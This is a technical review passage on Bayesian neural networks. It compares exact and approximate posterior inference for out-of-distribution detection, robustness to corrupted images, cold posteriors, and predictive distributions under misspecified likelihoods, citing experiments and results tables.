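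The settings of one approximation can affect out-of-distribution detection as much as the choice of method. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested 14 methods on photographs of faces. Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the AUROC on very different images from 0.726 to 0.796, compared with 0.678 for MFVI and 0.707 for SWAG. The higher dropout rate gave a better detector, but without a reference posterior, the improvement is no reason to think the approximation is closer to the exact posterior.

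### Whether a better prior would make exact inference useful

A defender of BNNs can accept this evidence and blame the prior. If the exact posterior detects out-of-distribution inputs poorly because common networks imply an unsuitable prior over functions, the remedy is to choose a better prior and then infer accurately. Results with the Gaussian kernel show that this can work in low dimensions, and the cosine network shows that a BNN can have nearly the same prior as a Gaussian process with that kernel.

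For images and text, the remedy needs a better measure of distance than raw pixels or words provide, and the features inside a trained network could provide one. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, applied a Gaussian kernel to the internal features of a robot-control network and used the exact Gaussian process variance as the score. For most deliberate changes to the camera images, instructions and other inputs, the score was at least as sensitive as disagreement between two separately trained networks, and it took up to about 50 times less computing time. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, placed an infinitely wide final layer on top of pretrained features and found it better calibrated than a finite one.

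These results support the idea of a distance-aware prior, but Keller and colleagues' score is the exact variance of a separate, simpler model that takes the robot network's features as inputs, not the epistemic uncertainty of the network itself. Computing the score requires no output values. The method fails if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same features. Much of the benefit seems to come from measuring distance in a good feature space, and the Mahalanobis detector also measures distance this way, without a posterior over weights.

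Building such a prior into the weights of an ordinary BNN is harder. D'Angelo and Henning discuss methods that adjust a weight prior until the network's functions resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process, but all of these methods need a set of inputs on which to enforce the resemblance. In one example, a tanh network 3,000 units wide matched the process only within the range chosen in advance. To cover unfamiliar inputs, the modeller therefore has to anticipate them, much as if training on examples of them, and such inputs are by definition hard to list beforehand.

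A prior that helps detection can hurt prediction. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two exact Gaussian processes to 35 noisy points from a sine curve. The one with a periodic kernel, which encodes that the function repeats, had a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the one with a Gaussian kernel, and a higher marginal likelihood. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the data, because the kernel extends the repeating pattern there. That low uncertainty is justified for prediction, since the sine curve does continue, but it makes the model useless for detecting inputs outside the training range.

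The reply therefore works only for problems where high uncertainty away from the data is a reasonable belief about the function. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that OOD benchmarks could fairly test inference on these problems. One would first establish that the exact posterior detects OOD inputs well, for instance with an infinite-width Gaussian process, and then check whether approximations for the matching finite network have lower AUROC the more they differ from the exact posterior.

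## Cases where the more exact predictive performs worse

Long HMC runs are surprisingly bad at classifying noisy or blurred photographs, which requires recognising what they show, whereas out-of-distribution detection only requires flagging unusual inputs. Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same test photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. HMC had matched or beaten every method that needed less computation on the ordinary photographs, but on the corrupted ones it did no better than a single ordinarily trained network.

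| Method | Total variation from HMC, corrupted images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinarily trained network | 0.334 | 71.0% |
| MFVI | 0.245 | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 0.220 | 77.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 0.214 | 78.8% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 0.205 | 73.4% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 0.203 | 78.2% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 0.194 | 76.4% |
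| HMC | – | 70.9% |

Accuracy rises steadily as methods get closer to HMC, from the single network to Langevin dynamics, but the three methods closer to HMC than Langevin dynamics are all less accurate than it is. For particular corruptions, HMC can be much less accurate than even a single network. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single network.

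### Weights that the training data leave free

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that have no effect on the training predictions. Some corner pixels are black in every MNIST digit, for example, so their value is always zero. The weights attached to such a pixel always multiply zero and can't affect the likelihood. If the prior makes a weight $w$ of this kind independent of all the others, its exact posterior is simply its prior:

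$$p(w,\theta_{\text{rest}}\mid D)=p(w)\,p(\theta_{\text{rest}}\mid D).$$

Ordinary training with weight decay instead approximates the peak of the posterior. If a weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero and does not affect the fit to the training data, its value at that peak is zero.

A small network shows how this can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the output is the average of 100 hidden units, each computing $\max(0,\,x_1+w_ix_2)$, and $x_2$ was zero throughout training. The weights $w_i$ then keep their standard Gaussian prior. The network assigns an input to class A if the output is above 1.5 and to class B otherwise. An input with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ gives an output of 1, so it belongs to class B.

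When corruption raises $x_2$ to 3, the point estimate still outputs 1 because $w_i=0$ for every unit, and its answer is still right. Under the exact posterior, each unit computes $\max(0,\,1+3z)$ with its own random $z$. The ReLU cuts off the negative values but keeps the large positive ones, so the network's mean output across posterior draws rises to 1.76, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. About nine draws in ten therefore give class A, and so does their average.

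The non-linearity is essential, because in Bayesian linear regression the positive and negative errors cancel, so the predictive mean equals the point estimate's prediction and only the uncertainty grows.

The same argument applies to any exact linear relationship among the inputs. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, the training data don't constrain the difference between their weights. In convolutional networks, the relationship has to hold within the small patches that the first layer processes. Random noise breaks such relationships, whereas shifting an image leaves its patches mostly unchanged, which fits the pattern of HMC's failures. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added noise to MNIST along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, HMC's accuracy fell sharply, while the point estimate's hardly changed. Along the 50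 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

A very small training set also leaves many directions in weight space unconstrained, and HMC can then do worse than a point estimate even on ordinary test images. With 50 labelled digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate and the point estimate 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both were about 90% accurate. This matters for active learning, which often starts with only a few dozen labels.

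### Why cheaper approximations escape

Deep ensembles average several point estimates, each with small weights in the directions that the data don't constrain. SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights from late in training, when weight decay has already shrunk them in those directions. Monte Carlo dropout deletes units from a network trained by something close to ordinary point estimation. All three methods keep these weights small because of how they train, not because they detect that the data don't constrain them.

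MFVI only partly avoids HMC's fragility on corrupted images. In the earlier example of two nearly equal inputs, the mean-field variance at $(1,-1)$ was only a tenth of the exact variance. This serious approximation error suppresses the variation that causes the fragility. A Gaussian approximation with full correlations would fix the error but restore the fragility. When a single pixel is always zero, MFVI has no such protection, because independent Gaussians can accurately represent the prior on that pixel's weight.

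Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared a point estimate, MFVI and HMC on MNIST with a fully connected network. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy was 70.6% for the point estimate, 62.5% for MFVI and 43.2% for HMC. When they changed the brightness, accuracy was 68.9% for MFVI, 50.6% for the point estimate and 22.3% for HMC.

Their explanation doesn't account for Langevin dynamics, which targets the same posterior as HMC but had the best accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The sampler may not have run long enough for the free weights to spread to their full prior width. Researchers could check this by measuring how widely its samples spread in the directions where the training images vary least.

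The fault here lies in the model. The HMC chains disagreed with one another on corrupted images, so the exact size of the accuracy gap is uncertain, but the result about free weights is a theorem about the exact posterior and needs no sampler. Changing the prior while still using HMC also helped a great deal. The proposed prior for the first layer's weights is

$$\mathcal{N}(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

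where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so a posterior that falls back on the prior does little damage. With a convolutional network on MNIST, this raised HMC's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%.

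This prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles overall on CIFAR-10, but HMC still did worse than the point estimate on images with altered contrast. The prior also lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% when ten pixels revealed the class during training but not at test time. It did little for fog or changes in brightness, for which the paper proposes another prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights small.

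Someone who expects corrupted inputs therefore has good reason not to seek a closer approximation to the exact posterior under the standard Gaussian prior. The experiments suggest fixing the prior first, because a better approximation to the original posterior would also perform poorly on those inputs.

### Cold posteriors

Another challenge to exact inference arises on ordinary test data. A cold posterior is

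$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T},\qquad T<1,$$

and the ordinary posterior has a temperature $T$ of 1. Setting $T=0.1$ is equivalent to counting each observation ten times and, for a Gaussian prior, dividing the prior variance by ten. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning this is overconfident.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that lowering the temperature $T$ below 1 improved predictions, even though $T=1$ corresponds to the exact posterior. They used stochastic-gradient MCMC to sample the weights of two networks, a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews. At $T=1$, both predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. The image classifier improved greatly below $T=0.1$ and stayed better down to 0.0001, while the text classifier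 did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues asked why researchers should work on approximating the exact posterior more accurately if it predicts poorly.

Wenzel and colleagues checked whether poor sampling caused the effect. On synthetic data drawn from the model's own prior, $T=1$ must be best on average, and both their sampler and HMC performed best at that temperature. The networks in that test had only ten units per layer, so the test is weaker evidence about a ResNet-20, but they also found no serious sampling errors when they ran diagnostics on the large networks. They suspected the prior. Networks drawn at random from it tended to put nearly all the CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes. But changing the prior variance from 0.001 to 10 didn't remove the effect.

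One proposed explanation for the advantage of cold posteriors is data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped their training images, so the network saw more variation than the likelihood accounts for. A cold posterior, which is sharper than the exact one, partly compensates for this. When Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code without augmentation, the advantage disappeared.

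Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, because that model had an ordinary likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues sampled the same text network with HMC and found that $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the temperatures they tried. But they changed the prior as well as the sampler, using a variance of 1/40 where Wenzel and colleagues had used 1, so either change could account for the different result.

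Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that the more exact predictive performs worse because common priors greatly overestimate the label noise in benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, whose labels are mostly right. A person would expect to learn almost nothing from a second label for a clear photograph of a cat, but the model treats the first label as much weaker evidence than a person would.

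In Gaussian process regression with prior covariance $K$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior at temperature $T$ is the exact posterior of another model with prior covariance $TK$ and noise variance $T\sigma^2$. The predictive mean stays the same and the variance is multiplied by $T$. Tuning the temperature therefore means choosing a different model and doing exact inference in it. Adlam, Snoek and Smith found no such exact equivalence for classification, though a lower temperature can still express the belief that relabelling the data would give little new information.

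Sharpening can also correct an inference error. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* shows this for linear regression with a correct prior and likelihood. Cooling a mean-field posterior to temperature $T$ multiplies its variances by $T$ and leaves its mean unchanged. (Reweighting only the KL term, as Zhang and Randrianarisoa did, also moves the mean.) In the two-weight example, a temperature of 0.53 would correct the mean-field variance at $(1,1)$, but correcting it at $(1,-1)$ would require 10.

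The correction can be much larger in high dimensions. Suppose a model has 1,024 weights with prior variance 1, and the data reduce the variance to 0.01 along one direction that involves all of them equally. The mean-field variance in that direction is about 0.91, so matching the exact value of 0.01 requires a temperature of about 0.011.

On real regression datasets with 500 fixed features, the mean-field approximation matched the exact predictive on ordinary test data best at a temperature below 1, whichever measure of distance was used. For inputs unlike the training data, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1. In this setting, a cold posterior is closer to the exact predictive on ordinary inputs, so its better predictions are not an argument against exact inference. But this can't explain Wenzel and colleagues' original result, because they didn't use a mean-field approximation.

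The dispute had narrowed by 2026 but not ended. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and reject the idea that the posterior itself is the wrong target. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites contrary work from 2022 reporting that the effect depends on the architecture and persists in some models without augmentation. *Priors Matter* (2025) also found the effect in reinforcement learning, where agents that used a BNN to estimate the value of their actions scored higher on simplified Atari games at lower temperatures, across 50 runs per setting.

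The evidence no longer supports a general claim that exact BNN posteriors predict badly, since HMC at $T=1$ beat deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 and film reviews. When cooling improves predictions, the cause could be an unsuitable prior, a likelihood with the wrong amount of evidence or noise, or an approximation with too much variance. The improvement comes from getting closer to the original model's exact predictive only in the last case. Researchers who tune the temperature on validation data should therefore check the result against a reference for the exact predictive before reporting it as better inference.

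### An exact predictive that may not narrow

When HMC or stochastic-gradient sampling gives a strange result, the result may come from the sampler's approximation rather than the exact posterior. Fisher and Marzouk (2025) avoid this problem in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* by choosing a prior for which they can calculate the predictive distribution exactly. They allow the weights below the final layer to take only $J$ possible values, $\Theta_1,\dots,\Theta_J$, with prior probabilities $\rho_j$. The $p$ final-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance $1/p$.

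Once the lower weights are known, only a Bayesian linear regression remains, and its prediction is Gaussian. The full predictive is a weighted mixture of these Gaussians:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(y_*;\,m_j,\,v_j),\qquad \pi_j=\frac{\rho_j\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,0,\,K_j+\gamma^2I)}{\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,0,\,K_k+\gamma^2I)} .$$

Here $\gamma^2$ is the noise variance, and $K_j$ contains the inner products of the training inputs' final-layer features under $\Theta_j$, divided by $p$. The mean $m_j$ and variance $v_j$ follow from the Gaussian process formulas given earlier, with $K_j$ as the covariance matrix and $\gamma^2$ added to the variance for observation noise. The weight $\pi_j$ is large when the features from $\Theta_j$ explain the training outputs well compared with those from the other $\Theta$ values.

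Suppose two candidate networks explain the data equally well, but one predicts 1 and the other −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The exact predictive has two peaks and an overall standard deviation of 1.02. An approximation built around either network would have a standard deviation of 0.2. A single Gaussian with the right mean and variance would be centred on 0, where the exact density is almost zero.

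Fisher and Marzouk looked for such cases in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. They drew 200,000 candidates for the lower-layer weights from a Gaussian and set the noise variance to 0.01. The inputs had 10, 100 or 1,000 dimensions, and the numbers of observations and hidden units each ranged from half to twice the input dimension. With ten dimensions, up to 98% of the candidates received a weight above one in a million. With more dimensions, a single candidate often dominated when there were about as many observations as hidden units. When those two numbers were further apart, many candidates contributed, and some of the predictive distributions had several peaks.

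In another experiment, they built 1,000 candidates designed to explain the training outputs equally well. Several peaks then appeared even when the numbers of observations and hidden units were equal. The predictive distribution also did not narrow as the data, the input dimension and the width grew in proportion, and with 0.7 observations per input dimension, its variance increased.

When the numbers of input dimensions, observations and hidden units grow in proportion, the number of weights per observation also grows. With 100 input dimensions, 70 observations and 70 hidden units, the network has 7,070 weights, or 101 per observation. Multiplying all three numbers by ten gives 700,700 weights, or 1,001 per observation. Rügamer's result that extra hidden units need not add predictive uncertainty is for a fixed network and a growing dataset, so the two findings don't conflict.

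Inference is exact here, so any fault must lie in the priors, and both are artificial. Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that more candidates might fill the space between the peaks or reveal one that dominates. They also used the training outputs to construct the candidates in the second experiment, so that distribution isn't a prior in the usual sense. The failure to narrow comes from that experiment, and nobody has shown that it occurs under an ordinary continuous prior.

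They also did not show that a narrower approximation predicts better, although they suggest that the full Bayesian predictive distribution may be poorly calibrated. A wide distribution is correct if the modeller believes in all the candidates and the data can't separate them. Matching the exact predictive distribution is then still a sensible goal, and an approximation around one good solution is overconfident. If the modeller doesn't believe in all the candidates, the remedy is a prior that favours some over others.

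### Distributions trained to predict

A method can also skip the posterior and adjust a distribution over weights until its averaged predictions fit the data. Procházka (2026), in *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors*, compared this approach with posterior inference for the last layer of a network. The negative ELBO splits exactly into three parts:

$$-\mathcal{L}(q)=\sum_n-\log\mathbb{E}_q\big(p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\big)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+B(q).$$

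The first part scores the averaged prediction for each observation, and the second is the usual KL penalty. The remaining term, $B(q)$, is never negative and penalises differences among the sampled weights' predictions. If two equally likely weight settings give an observed label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.5 and its negative log is 0.69. The average of the two negative logs is 1.20, so the observation adds 0.51 to $B$. Keeping $B$ makes the optimum an approximation to the posterior, while removing it trains the distribution for prediction.

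When the likelihood is wrong, the exact posterior can predict less accurately than an approximate one. Suppose daily counts have a mean of 2 on half the days and 18 on the other half, and the inputs don't show which days are which. A Poisson model assumes that the variance equals the mean. With plenty of data, its exact posterior concentrates on a mean of 10, so it predicts a variance of 10, but the true variance is 74. A distribution over weights that is trained for prediction can match the true variance by staying spread out, so that the predicted mean varies between 2 and 18.

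Procházka tested this on synthetic and real counts. The table gives the extra negative log-likelihood per test observation, in nats, compared with the distribution trained for prediction. The last column gives the results of refitting the last layer with the ELBO while keeping the predictive mean and the network's features fixed.

| Data | HMC | ELBO, stopped early | ELBO, fixed mean and features |
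|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Poisson–lognormal | 12 | 1.15 | 9.39 |
| Synthetic, negative binomial | 5 | 1.11 | 8.31 |
| Synthetic, Poisson (model correct) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bike counts | – | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| News article shares | – | 0.61 | 48.2 |

A loss of 5 nats means that HMC typically gave the observed count about 1/150 of the probability that its competitor did. HMC's predictions were almost identical to those of a plain Poisson model with a single fitted mean. The ELBO solutions with early stopping did much better on the synthetic data because training ended before they reached their optimum. With longer training, they moved towards the same poor predictions as HMC. Better inference therefore made the predictions worse, but only where the Poisson assumption failed.

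The fault is again in the model, specifically its likelihood. Replacing the Poisson likelihood with a negative binomial, which has a parameter for extra variance, cut the loss on the synthetic and bike data from 2–9 nats to 0.01–0.05 nats. Procházka recommends this as the first remedy for count data. In Gaussian regression, where the model can learn the noise level, the loss was typically a few tenths of a nat in the controlled comparison. These results concern only the last layer, and the behaviour of deeper layers is less certain.

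Training for prediction makes the spread of the weights represent noise in the data, so it no longer measures epistemic uncertainty. The log-likelihood doesn't measure this loss. When the spread was used to detect shifted inputs, its AUROC was 0.58 to 0.74, compared with 0.88 to 0.95 for the distribution that approximated the posterior. Refitting an exact posterior to the same features recovered most of the difference, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.96. Fidelity to the exact posterior can therefore still be useful under a wrong likelihood if the user needs epistemic uncertainty. At the last layer, a user can keep both distributions, one for predicting outcomes and the other for detecting inputs about which the data provide little information.
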